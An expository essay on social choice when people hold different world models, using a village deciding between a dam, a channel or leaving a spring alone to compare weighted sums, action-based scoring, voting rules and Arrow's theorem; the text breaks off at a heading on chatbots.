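# Bargaining and voting over shared actions instead of over world states

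## Why values set in different world models are hard to add up

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Most of its rules start from a list of possible outcomes that every member understands in the same way. Members rank or score the outcomes, and the rule combines the rankings or scores. Other schemes start from a list of actions instead. Members score each action by the results they themselves expect, then vote, bargain or draw lots over the actions.

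The reason to bargain over actions instead of world states is that people's world models can differ deeply. A world model is a person's account of what exists, how it behaves and how likely things are. The kinds of things and variables in it make up its ontology. Many of the variables are hidden, meaning that people infer them and never observe them directly. Another person's happiness is a hidden variable, and so is the peace of a spirit, for people whose ontology includes spirits. Two people who disagree about how likely something is still both have it in their ontologies, but if their ontologies differ, one person may value something that the other's ontology doesn't include.

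Suppose the people of a village can build a Dam at their spring, dig a Channel, or Leave the spring alone. Ana cares whether the spring's guardian spirit is at peace, Ben cares whether the wetland below the spring is healthy, and Chen cares whether the village's families flourish. None of them can observe what they care about directly, so each infers it from evidence. Ana reads signs that her grandparents taught her, Ben counts frogs and tests the water, and Chen notices who is moving away.

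### People value what they infer

Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that nearly all human values are about things people infer within their own models of the world, such as trees, people and moods. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a friend who looks happy, so the value is not about sense data. Nor do people value the microscopic state of the world, since they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

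An inferred thing may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could determine whether the wish comes true. Wentworth calls talk of such values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function an input of the wrong kind. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in somebody else's model, correspond to the hidden variables in this person's model, and to work out what "correspond" means. Wentworth had in mind an AI system trying to help a human. The system may predict poorly if it plans with the human's model, but a better model of its own may not contain the things the human values. A village council trying to help Ana faces much the same problem.

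Learning that something you care about does not exist can leave you unsure what to value. Demski (2021) gives an example in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Suppose that you and nearly everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and that your reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives all depend on those ghosts. Then you learn that there are none. Ghosts that do not exist cannot be unhappy, but you still have to decide what to do with the values they justified. You might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop everything the ghosts justified, or sort through your values one at a time. Demski argues that you would not trust your first reaction to be right. An outsider who chose for you would be deciding what you should value rather than translating your existing values.

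The difficulty can arise without anything supernatural. Demski's other example is depression, which people talk about as a single underlying condition, while many psychologists take it to be a cluster of troubles that make one another worse. A helper who understood every link in the cluster might have no variable called "depression". The health of Ben's wetland could easily be the same sort of summary.

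Values can sometimes be translated from one world model to another. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied an agent that replaces its ontology while its possible actions and observations stay the same. In one example, the agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for a mapping between the two sets of positions that would make each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The best mapping it found matched the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old interior ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. But the two models are almost the same, and de Blanc described the method as ad hoc.

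Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two people who make identical predictions about everything they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They give a general condition under which the first person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second's is. When the observations are divided into two parts, the first person's variable must account for everything the parts have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known, and each part alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because it can be determined from any chunk of the gas and the chunks are independent given the temperature. Each part must be enough on its own because the second person could use either part itself as the explanation, and the first person's variable would have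 to be a function of that part too.

Variables that pass the test do not always exist, and the peace of Ana's spirit may not qualify. We would have to be able to infer it from, for example, the flow of the spring alone and also from the luck of the herds alone, and it would have to explain whatever connects the two. Ben's account of the same facts would then determine whether "the spirit is at peace", however he framed it.

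### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding up people's values is due to the economist John Harsanyi: Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It relies on the idea of expected utility. A lottery is a random choice among options with stated probabilities. If a lottery gives outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_k$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, its expected utility is

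$$U(p) = p_1U(x_1) + \dots + p_kU(x_k),$$

and a person whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will rank lotteries by this number.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to assign utilities, using the example of a person who likes bananas best and coconuts least. If a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0, the utility of a strawberry is the probability of getting a banana, and otherwise a coconut, that would make this person indifferent between the gamble and a strawberry. Other fruits could have served as the endpoints. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences they represent.

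Harsanyi's theorem concerns a social observer, meaning whoever judges on behalf of the group. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it as follows. Suppose that every member ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the observer does too. Suppose also that the observer respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it as well. Then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

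$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b,$$

with every weight $a_i$ positive. Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only the part about indifference, which leaves the signs of the weights open.

Two coin flips show why the observer must add the two people's values. On the first coin, heads gives both people a treat and tails gives them nothing. On the second, heads gives a treat to one person and tails gives a treat to the other. Each person has an even chance of a treat with either coin, so both are indifferent between the coins, and the observer must be too. The observer also ranks by expected utility. If the value of no treats is set at zero, half the value of both treats together must equal half the value of the first treat alone plus half the value of the second alone. The value of both treats together is therefore the sum of their separate values.

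Every utility function in this argument takes its inputs from the same list. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) describes the usual setting as lotteries over a pre-existing set of "prizes". Voting theory relies on the same assumption. Mongin and Pivato remark that in the natural reading of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the founding result of modern social choice theory, voters agree on how to describe the alternatives they rank.

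The village has no such list. Ana counts "the spirit is at peace" as an outcome, but Ben's model contains no such state, so he has neither a utility nor a probability for it. The term $U_{\text{Ben}}(\text{spirit at peace})$ is therefore undefined rather than zero, and any sum that includes it is undefined too.

A planner might try to repair the list by writing down every combination: spirit at peace or not, wetland healthy or not, families flourishing or not. That makes eight combined outcomes, and each villager's utility could depend on one part and ignore the others. To compare the Dam with leaving the spring alone, though, the planner needs the probability of each combination under each action, and those probabilities have to come from some world model. Ana's model would commit the planner to the spirit. Ben's model gives no probability for the spirit's peace, which leaves Ana's utility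 function without an input. The planner could plug the hole with a fixed number, zero perhaps, but then Ana's term is the same for every action and her wishes drop out of the decision. (Even with a common list, unanimity and a single expected-utility ranking for the group come into conflict once people's probabilities differ as well as their utilities.)

The planner's one remaining option is to rely on Ana about the spirit, Ben about the wetland and Chen about the families. But that amounts to working out how good each action looks in each person's own model, which requires a list of actions but not a list of combined outcomes.

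### Scoring the actions

People do settle disputes by agreeing on actions. In 2002 Ngāti Naho, a Māori kin group in New Zealand's Waikato region, objected to a new stretch of highway because it would destroy the lair of Karutahi, their taniwha (a supernatural being that lives in water). The *NZ Herald* reported that roadwork stopped and was to restart after the two sides agreed on a 30-metre rock fill beside the swamp where Karutahi lived. *Taniwha today*, a page of the government encyclopedia Te Ara, instead says the road was partially rerouted. In both accounts the parties agreed on what to build, which does not require everyone to believe in Karutahi.

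For the spring, let each villager give the good state of their own hidden variable a utility of 10 and the bad state 0. Ana is certain that a Dam would disturb the spirit and that leaving the spring alone would not, and she gives the Channel a 0.7 chance of keeping the peace. Ben is certain that the wetland will be healthy with a Dam and will fail if nobody does anything. Chen thinks the same about the families, and is a little more hopeful about the Channel than Ben is. A person's score for an action is its expected utility, worked out wholly in that person's model:

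$$\text{score}_i(a) = \sum_{s \in S_i} P_i(s \mid a)\, u_i(s).$$

$S_i$ is the set of states in person $i$'s own ontology, $P_i(s \mid a)$ is the probability $i$ assigns to state $s$ if the village takes action $a$, and $u_i(s)$ is the utility $i$ assigns to that state. Ana's score for the Channel is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Each cell of the table shows the probability of the good state, then the score.

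| Person | Good state | Dam | Channel | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The spirit is at peace | 0 → **0** | 0.7 → **7** | 1 → **10** |
| Ben | The wetland is healthy | 1 → **10** | 0.7 → **7** | 0 → **0** |
| Chen | The families flourish | 1 → **10** | 0.8 → **8** | 0 → **0** |

The sets $S_i$ need not overlap, but the approach depends on the villagers sharing the same actions, so all three must mean the same thing by "dig a Channel".

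An action-based scheme is any rule that takes only the nine bold numbers, or the rankings they imply, and returns an action or a lottery over actions. It does not use the spirits, wetlands, families or probabilities behind those numbers. For example, the rule would receive the same 7 if Ana were instead certain that the Channel would leave the spirit in a half-contented state worth 7 to her.

The scores still describe how each villager would choose. Ana's 7 for the Channel means that she is indifferent between the Channel and a lottery with a 70% chance of Leave and a 30% chance of the Dam. Ben is indifferent between the Channel and a lottery with a 70% chance of the Dam and a 30% chance of Leave, and for Chen those chances are 80% and 20%. The villagers can hold lotteries by drawing lots, and each of them scores a lottery by averaging the scores of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.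 A fair coin toss between the Dam and Leave is therefore worth 5 to each of them.

All three prefer the Channel, which gives them 7, 7 and 8, to that coin flip. An option is Pareto-efficient when no other option is better for someone and worse for no one, each judging by their own scores, so the coin flip is not efficient. Neither is any other lottery that gives both Dam and Leave some chance, because shifting an equal amount of probability from each to the Channel makes everyone better off. The three plain actions are all efficient. Ana loses 7 points if the group moves from the Channel to the Dam, Ben loses 7 and Chen loses 8 if it moves from the Channel to Leave, and a switch between Dam and Leave in either direction makes someone worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore rules out some lotteries but doesn't settle which of the three actions to choose.

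All three people now have a number for everything on the list, so a weighted sum is defined, but the winner can depend on the range of each person's scale. When everyone scores from 0 to 10, the totals are 20 for the Dam, 22 for the Channel and 10 for Leave, so the Channel wins. That range was only a convention. If Ana had the same preferences but used a scale from 0 to 100, the totals would be 20, 85 and 100, and the village would leave the spring alone. In general, if Ana's scores count $w$ times, the totals are 20, $15 + 7w$ and $10w$. The Dam wins when $w$ is below 5/7, the Channel when it is between 5/7 and 5, and Leave when it is above 5. Shifting Ana's zero doesn't change the winner, because it adds the same amount to every total.

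The villagers' preferences don't determine the right $w$. Knowing how strongly each person feels would help, but Mongin and Pivato explain, following Amartya Sen's objection to Harsanyi, that utilities of this kind record which gambles a person would take and don't by themselves measure strength of feeling. Ana's 10 and Ben's 10 may stand for very different strengths of feeling.

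## What it takes for people to share an action

Ana, Ben and Chen could all score the Dam because they took it to be the same option, whatever they expected from it. The standard theory of decisions under uncertainty doesn't allow for such an option. Its founder, the statistician Leonard Savage, treated an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world (Gaifman and Liu 2015, *Context-Dependent Utilities*). For example, carrying an umbrella is the function that gives "dry" if it rains and "burdened for nothing" if it doesn't.

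On that definition, the villagers share no actions. Ana's Dam is a function from states of the spirit to the spirit's peace or anger, and Ben's is a function from states of the water to a healthy or failed wetland. The inputs and outputs differ, so these are two acts with the same name. If actions must be such functions, people need a common ontology before they can share a list of actions, and bargaining over actions instead of world states gains them nothing.

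### Defining actions without their results

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) point out that people choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank", which do not come with a set of states. In their theory, a choice is a small program that combines basic actions using instructions of the form "if this test is true, do one thing, otherwise do another". They prove that anyone whose preferences among these programs meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility over some set of states and outcomes. The proof constructs these states and outcomes from that one person's preferences, so another person's states and outcomes may be entirely different.

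In one example, an investor judges Google's prospects by its price/earnings ratio, while another uses astrological tables. Neither understands the other's reasons, but they can still trade as long as both recognise "buy 100 shares of Google" and "sell 100 shares of Google" as actions they can take. Describing the same trade in Savage's framework would require a single set of states that covers both investors' concerns.

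Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, precisely define what people must share when decisions come in sequence. They represent each person's view of the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The world is in some hidden state, the decision-maker receives an observation and takes an action, the state changes, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. Two people's problems are compatible if any policy for one is also a policy for the other, which means they must have the same actions, observations and number of steps but can differ in everything else.

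| Part of the problem | Common or private | At the spring |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Common | Dam, Channel, Leave |
| Observations | Common | Frog counts, dead birds, families moving away |
| Number of steps | Common | One decision now, or one each year for ten years |
| States | Private | The spirit's mood for Ana, the wetland's health for Ben |
| How actions change states | Private | Ana expects a Dam to disturb the spirit |
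| How states produce observations | Private | Dead birds suggest anger to Ana and bad water to Ben |
| Utilities | Private | 10 for the good state of one's own hidden variable |

Suppose the village follows a policy $\pi$, and let $h_t$ be everything observed and done up to the choice at step $t$. Person $i$'s probability for a whole course of events is

$$P_i(\bar s, \bar o, \bar a; \pi) = P_i(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_i(o_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P_i(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

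where $\bar s$, $\bar o$ and $\bar a$ are the sequences of states, observations and actions. The only factor that is the same for everybody is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the chance that the policy takes action $a_t$ after that history. Each person scores the policy by its expected utility under their own probabilities, just as the villagers scored their three actions. (Critch and Russell needed the definition for a theorem about which joint policies are Pareto-efficient.)

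Shared observations start to matter once a plan contains an "if", because everyone has to be able to tell whether the condition is met. "Dig the Channel, and fill it in if more than three dead birds turn up at the spring" is a policy for everyone. Ben may think the birds don't matter, but he can count them, and he can score the plan once he has some idea of how many to expect. "Dig the Channel, and fill it in if the spirit is angry" is not a policy for Ben, who has no such state in his model, or for Ana, who can only judge the spirit's mood by signs.

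### Vague labels

In the mathematics, two people have the same actions if their sets of actions are equal, but real people have to find out whether they mean the same thing by the same words. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, study actions described only by an intended effect, written $do(\varphi)$ and meaning "somehow make $\varphi$ true". For example, everybody agrees that if a government raises the minimum wage to $15, it will be $15, but they may disagree about whether businesses will close or replace workers with machines. In their theory, a decision-maker fills in the missing details by picking the closest state in which $\varphi$ holds, and what counts as closest depends on that person's view of the world. They treat one decision-maker at a time and leave open what happens when several people fill in the details differently.

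Whether the villagers share an action depends on which details they fill in differently. If Ana and Ben picture the same trench but disagree about what it will do, their scores already reflect that disagreement. But if Ana pictures a hand-dug ditch around the old stones and Ben pictures an excavator going straight through them, they have each given a 7 to a different project. The village could then choose "the Channel" and build something Ana never scored.

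One test is whether all three, watching the work, would agree that it was the Channel they had scored. If they wouldn't, the description needs more detail, but only enough that filling in the rest would not change anyone's score. The parties to the dispute over Karutahi's lair had something like this in their 30-metre rock fill, which is much easier to recognise than "a road that respects the taniwha".

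### Baptisms and ventilators

Philosophers disagree about whether baptising a child is the same action as wetting its head. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that someone who moves their body once performs one act, which we can describe in many ways. Alvin Goldman held that different descriptions can refer to different acts. A group making a decision doesn't have to settle this. It can list what somebody would physically do, such as pouring water on the child's head while saying certain words, and treat everything else as a result. Whether the child is then baptised is a hidden variable in the parents' world model, and an atheist uncle's model can leave it out.

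The physical description may have to be very fine, though. Under the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Responses to Questions Proposed on the validity of Baptism* (2020), a Catholic baptism is invalid if the minister says "We baptize you" instead of "I baptize you", and the person must be baptised again. The Vatican office reasoned that Christ baptises through the minister, so the minister cannot act in the name of the family and friends who have gathered. The uncle can't observe who is acting in this sense, but he can hear whether the minister says "I" or "we". If the list has a separate entry for each wording, the parents can score the two very differently while the uncle gives both the same score.

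People with nearly the same ontology can also disagree about which differences matter. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Gestis Verbisque* (2024) accepts that some ministers changed the words of sacraments with good intentions, perhaps believing that the new ones would be easier to understand. Some priests later learned that their own baptisms had used an invalid formula, which made their ordinations and the sacraments they had celebrated invalid too.

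Intention is harder to check because nobody can hear it. A minister must intend at least to do what the Church does, which the Dicastery calls an interior and subjective element of the sacrament. It says this intention normally shows in the minister's use of the established rite. The family can do much the same by putting the observable rite on the list and letting the parents lower their score if they doubt that this particular priest has the intention.

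Omissions cause trouble because people disagree about whether they count as actions. *Beyond cultural stereotyping*, a comparison of religious and secular views on dying, reports that Orthodox Jewish law forbids withdrawing treatment, which it considers an active step that shortens life, but sometimes permits withholding treatment, which it considers passive. Under this rule, a patient who wants to come off a ventilator needs somebody to take a forbidden step by switching it off.

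Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, describes Israel's 2005 law on dying patients. Patients may refuse the next session of a treatment that comes in sessions, such as dialysis. Nobody may actively disconnect a continuous treatment, such as ventilation, but it may end if it has been turned into a series of sessions. The drafters had in mind a ventilator with a timer, which a hospital manager had suggested to a rabbi in 1978. Staff reset the timer regularly, and the machine stops if they decide not to. In 2015 Barilan reported that a Jerusalem hospital's review board had just approved a pilot study.

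A secular doctor may think switching off the ventilator and letting the timer run out are morally the same, because the patient dies either way, but can still see that they are different actions. That is enough for both to go on a shared list. Listing them separately doesn't make the timer acceptable to everyone who objects to the switch. *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life*, a discussion of Jewish law and brain death, notes that some authorities require doctors to use every means of prolonging life.

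The timer also changes the effect of doing nothing, because an ordinary ventilator keeps running if nobody touches it, while one with a timer stops. "Leave the spring alone" is ambiguous in a similar way. If the villagers have always cleared silt from the spring in autumn, Ana might take Leave to mean that they stop, while Ben assumes that they carry on. To share an omission, people need to agree on what everybody will go on doing.

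Some rules define an action partly by a hidden variable. *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* quotes the sixteenth-century rabbi Joseph Karo, who forbade pulling the pillow from under a dying person but allowed people to remove something that was keeping the soul from leaving, such as the noise of a nearby woodchopper. Under these rules, whether switching off a ventilator is forbidden depends on what is keeping the soul from leaving. Everyone can recognise the action "switch off the ventilator", unlike "remove the hindrance", and anyone who follows Karo can judge which rule applies to it.

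### Who writes the list

Critch and Russell, like Blume and colleagues, take the set of actions as given. In practice, someone has to list the actions and can easily leave out good ones. Barilan points out that Israeli hospitals already had a ventilator that worked in sessions. Staff used it when moving patients around the building, and it ran on the pressure in an oxygen tank that they had to keep changing. A patient could have refused the next tank. The committee that drafted the law included experienced clinicians, yet it never discussed these machines. Barilan guesses that people already thought of them as life-saving equipment and so didn't consider them for ending treatment.

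If the list left out the Channel, the villagers would lose the one option that all three prefer to a coin toss between the Dam and Leave.

The wording of the list matters as well. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures showed how many patients out of 100 would survive, 18% preferred radiation, but when the same figures showed how many would die, 44% did. Whoever words the options can therefore shift the scores without changing the options themselves. (Listing one option as two can also change the result of some votes.)

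This is a good reason to let everybody add to the list. Ana might propose digging the Channel after leaving an offering at the spring. If she thinks the offering would raise the chance of keeping the peace from 0.7 to 0.9, she gives this option a 9. Ben and Chen think the offering makes no difference, so they still give it 7 and 8. The new option is better for Ana and no worse for anyone else, but Ben would never have thought of it.

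Ana might only be able to describe her favourite option in her own terms, such as "dig the Channel only if the spirit consents". Ben can't score that. He could score a policy that uses an observation in place of the spirit's consent: an elder sits by the spring for three nights, and the village digs if the elder says yes and leaves the spring alone otherwise. Suppose Ana is certain that the elder would read the spirit correctly. She then expects the village to dig only if the spirit doesn't mind, so she gives the policy a 10. Ben sees no connection between the elder's answer and the water, and thinks yes and no are equally likely. He therefore averages his scores for the Channel and Leave, which gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. By the same reasoning, Chen gives the policy a 4. Ben and Chen would both prefer the plain Channel, but they can score Ana's proposal, so it can be on the list of options.

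The translation isn't always this good. If Ana thought the elder was sometimes wrong, the policy would be worth less to her than the option she really wanted. If she wanted the villagers to dig with reverence, she could ask for silence or a ceremony, but she couldn't list reverence itself in a form that Ben could check. Ben's wishes are easier to write down because they can already be checked with frog counts and water tests. So even if everyone may propose options, the list will tend to suit people whose hidden variables have signs that others can recognise.

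### Agreeing on a model first

The alternative is to build a common model before bargaining. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes this for AI systems that have to bargain with each other. Two agents begin with private models of their situation. They report these models to each other, combine the reports into one model, and use it to reach an agreement instead of acting on their private models.

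Clifton's example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can stand firm or give way and the worst result is for both to stand firm. Each agent sees the payoffs with random error and plays its part in whichever equilibrium seems to have the higher total payoff. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The errors lead each agent to expect the other to give way a quarter of the time, so both stand firm. If the agents combine their models, they average the reported payoffs and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game.

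Each agent can gain by skewing its report in its own favour. To discourage this, the agents refuse to combine reports that differ too much and use their private models instead. But honest reports can also differ this much, so in Clifton's simple version some pairs of agents will fail to agree on a model. Clifton adds that the agents might agree on a model in which conflict is an equilibrium.

Ana and Ben would find this harder than Clifton's agents do. Those agents have tables with the same rows and columns and disagree only about a number, which they can average. A model with a spirit in it and a model without one have no obvious average. The more two ontologies differ, the more often a rule against distant reports would stop the parties from combining them. The villagers also have less to gain, because they are choosing one action for everybody, whereas Clifton's agents act separately and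 can collide.

Agreeing on categories can be wasteful even when nobody lies. In *Bargaining over a common conceptual space* (LiCalzi and Maagli, 2013), two agents each divide a disc into "left" and "right" with a straight line, and they have to settle on one common line. One agent chooses its top end and the other chooses its bottom end, each between the corresponding ends of the two original lines. Each agent wants the common line to differ from their own on as little of the disc as possible.

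If the original lines don't cross, each agent does best by refusing to move the end it controls. If the lines cross at the centre of the disc at an angle $\tau$, each agent in equilibrium moves its end away from its own line by

$$\arctan\left(\frac{\sin\tau}{\sqrt2+1+\cos\tau}\right).$$

When the lines are at right angles, this is 22.5 degrees, a quarter of the way towards the other agent's line. The common line then misses the centre, and a small triangle that both agents had put on the left ends up on the right. Each agent loses about 30% of the disc to the other's way of dividing it, by LiCalzi and Maagli's area formula, but would have lost only 25% if both had moved halfway. LiCalzi and Maagli call this the "conversers' dilemma".

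The villagers need only recognise the particular works on their list, so they don't have to define where channels end and dams begin. If they tried to, they could get into the same difficulty. Each of them might hold out over the part of the definition they controlled, and they could end up with "dam" covering a low weir that they had all considered part of a channel. LiCalzi and Maagli's agents agree from the start about one point on the far left of the disc and one on the far right, and they could skip the negotiation if those were the only things they had to choose between.

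They lose the chance to correct one another if they keep their models separate. Ben's water tests may be good evidence about whether families will stay, but an action-based scheme will not pass them on to Chen. The villagers can still share evidence before they score the actions, and they need not end up with the same model.

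## Voting on actions

Voting requires less information from people than any other way of combining their views of shared actions. Each villager only has to rank the Dam, the Channel and Leave, without saying how much better one is than another, so it makes no difference whether Ana's scale runs to 10 or to 100. But a vote treats a second choice the same whether the voter finds it nearly perfect or can barely stand it.

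Ana ranks Leave first, the Channel second and the Dam last. Ben and Chen both rank the Dam first, the Channel second and Leave last. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Pairwise majority compares each pair of options separately, and an option that wins all its comparisons is a Condorcet winner. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, so with three options a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

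| Rule | Dam | Channel | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Borda count (points) | **4** | 3 | 2 |

The Dam wins under all three rules, although it is the worst option for Ana and everyone scores the Channel at 7 or higher. The result would be the same if the Channel were worth 9.9 to each villager, or 0.1. The Borda count in effect assumes that a second choice is worth half as much as a first. If everyone had scored the Channel at 5, its total would have been 15 instead of 22, and the three totals (20, 15 and 10) would have been the Borda points multiplied by five.

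The three rules can produce different winners. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue wins under plurality and pairwise majority, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because nobody puts it last.

### Arrow's theorem

No rule based on rankings can have every property we might want. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group, with ties allowed, and proved that with two or more voters and three or more options no rule meets all of these conditions:

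- The rule returns a consistent group ranking for every combination of rankings that the voters might have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two. This is the independence condition.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

The theorem is only about rankings, so it applies to the villagers even though they have different reasons for theirs.

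The Borda count violates independence. If Ana moved Leave from first place to second, she would still prefer the Channel to the Dam, and nobody else's ranking would change. But the Dam's 4–3 lead over the Channel would become a 4–4 tie.

Plurality violates independence too. It now ranks Leave, with one vote, above the Channel, with none. If Ben moved the Channel above the Dam, the Channel and Leave would tie, even though nobody had changed how they rank those two. Plurality can also violate the unanimity condition lower down the ranking, because two options with no first places tie even if everybody prefers one to the other. This can't affect the winner, because at least one person ranks it first and so no other option is unanimously preferred to it.

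Pairwise majority meets the last three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose Ben comes to think that the Channel would harm the wetland more than doing nothing, and Chen learns that the Dam would flood some families' fields. Their rankings might then be:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Leave | Channel | Dam |
| Ben | Dam | Leave | Channel |
| Chen | Channel | Dam | Leave |

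Ana and Ben prefer Leave to the Channel, Ana and Chen prefer the Channel to the Dam, and Ben and Chen prefer the Dam to Leave. Each villager's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If the village votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. Plurality and Borda both give a three-way tie. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a cycle whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

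A village could settle a cycle by drawing lots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, called a maximal lottery. We can compare two lotteries by drawing an option from each and subtracting the number of voters who prefer the second option from the number who prefer the first. On average, a maximal lottery does at least as well as any other lottery in this comparison. In the cycle above, it gives each option a one-third chance. With the villagers' original rankings, it always chooses the Dam, because the Dam is a Condorcet winner.

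The villagers still have to decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that choosing a voting procedure is itself a moral decision, so a group can't avoid moral disagreement just by agreeing to vote. Ana would have good reason to agree, since all three rules select the Dam.

### Listing one option as three

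The result can also depend on how finely the list divides the options. Suppose the list now splits the Channel into three routes a few metres apart, and everybody slightly prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. There are now five options, so a first place is worth 4 Borda points.

| Voter | Dam | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
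| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chen | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | **9** | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Route 1 beats the Dam by 9 points to 8. The extra routes gave Ana two more options to put between Route 1 and the Dam, while Ben and Chen still had nothing to put between the Dam and Route 1. The village ends up with the option that has the highest total score, but only by luck, because Route 1 would still have won if everyone had scored the Channel at 1. Somebody who wanted the Dam could respond by listing two sites for it. If everyone preferred the same site, that site would beat Route 1 by 11 points to 10.

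Near-copies of this kind are called clones. They don't affect pairwise majority here, because the Dam still beats every route by two votes to one. Under plurality, clones can take votes from the option they copy. If Ben and Chen preferred different sites for the Dam, each site would get one vote and tie with Leave.

### When values have only an order

The best argument for voting is that some people may be able only to rank the actions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, make this argument for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as voters, weighted by the person's confidence in each. On their reading of Kant, for example, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Such a theory can be included in a vote but not in a weighted sum.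 The same would be true of Ana's views if her grandparents had taught her which acts offend the spirit most and she refused to compare those acts using gambles.

MacAskill and colleagues favour the Borda count. In one of their cases, a judge believes that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if the court acquits. The judge has 35% confidence in a theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. A second theory, with 34%, ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last, and a third, with 31%, ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. Conviction wins under plurality voting, although the judge is certain that a retrial is at least second best. Under the Borda count, the retrial wins with 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

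Pairwise majority would also choose the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject this rule because it can give someone who votes honestly a result they like less than the one they would have got by staying at home. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that, with four or more options, this can happen under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. With only three options, some of these rules avoid the problem, so the villagers could still use pairwise majority if they chose carefully how to settle cycles.

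The Borda count's weakness is cloning, where splitting one option into near-identical options can change the recommendation. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie in which someone can stop a runaway train from killing five people, either by flicking a switch, which kills one person on another track, or by pushing a man in front of the train. Given a certain mix of moral theories, the Borda count recommends flicking the switch. But if the switch can go left or right, listing these as two options makes the Borda count recommend doing nothing.

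Their remedy is a measure that gives each option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. Splitting an option also splits its size. Each voter then gives an option a Borda score equal to the total size of the options they rank below it minus the total size of those they rank above it. In the train example, this restores the original answer however finely we divide the switch.

This measure doesn't work as well at the spring. If the Dam, the Channel and Leave each have size 1/3, each of the three routes has size 1/9. Every villager ranks options of total size 5/9 below Route 1 and 3/9 above it, so Route 1 scores 2/9 from each villager and 6/9 in total. The Dam gets 6/9 from Ben, 6/9 from Chen and −6/9 from Ana, which also makes 6/9. The Dam now ties instead of losing, but with a fourth route it would lose again, by 8/12 to 9/12. In the train example nobody cares which way the switch goes,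 whereas all the villagers slightly prefer the same route, and a ranking records that slight preference like any other. The villagers would also have to agree on the sizes, and it isn't obvious why a dam and a channel should count as equally large.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count only for theories that just rank the options. If theories score the options on scales that can't be compared, they would rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance (a standard measure of spread) and then add them up. They call this variance voting and defend it as a way to give each theory equal influence. At the spring, it gives the Channel 1.10, the Dam 0.61 and Leave −1.71 (with each villager's average set to zero), so the Channel wins. Ana can't gain by using a scale from 0 to 100. But if she really did care ten times as much as the others, the rescaling would remove that difference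 too.

### Chatbots trained on comparisons

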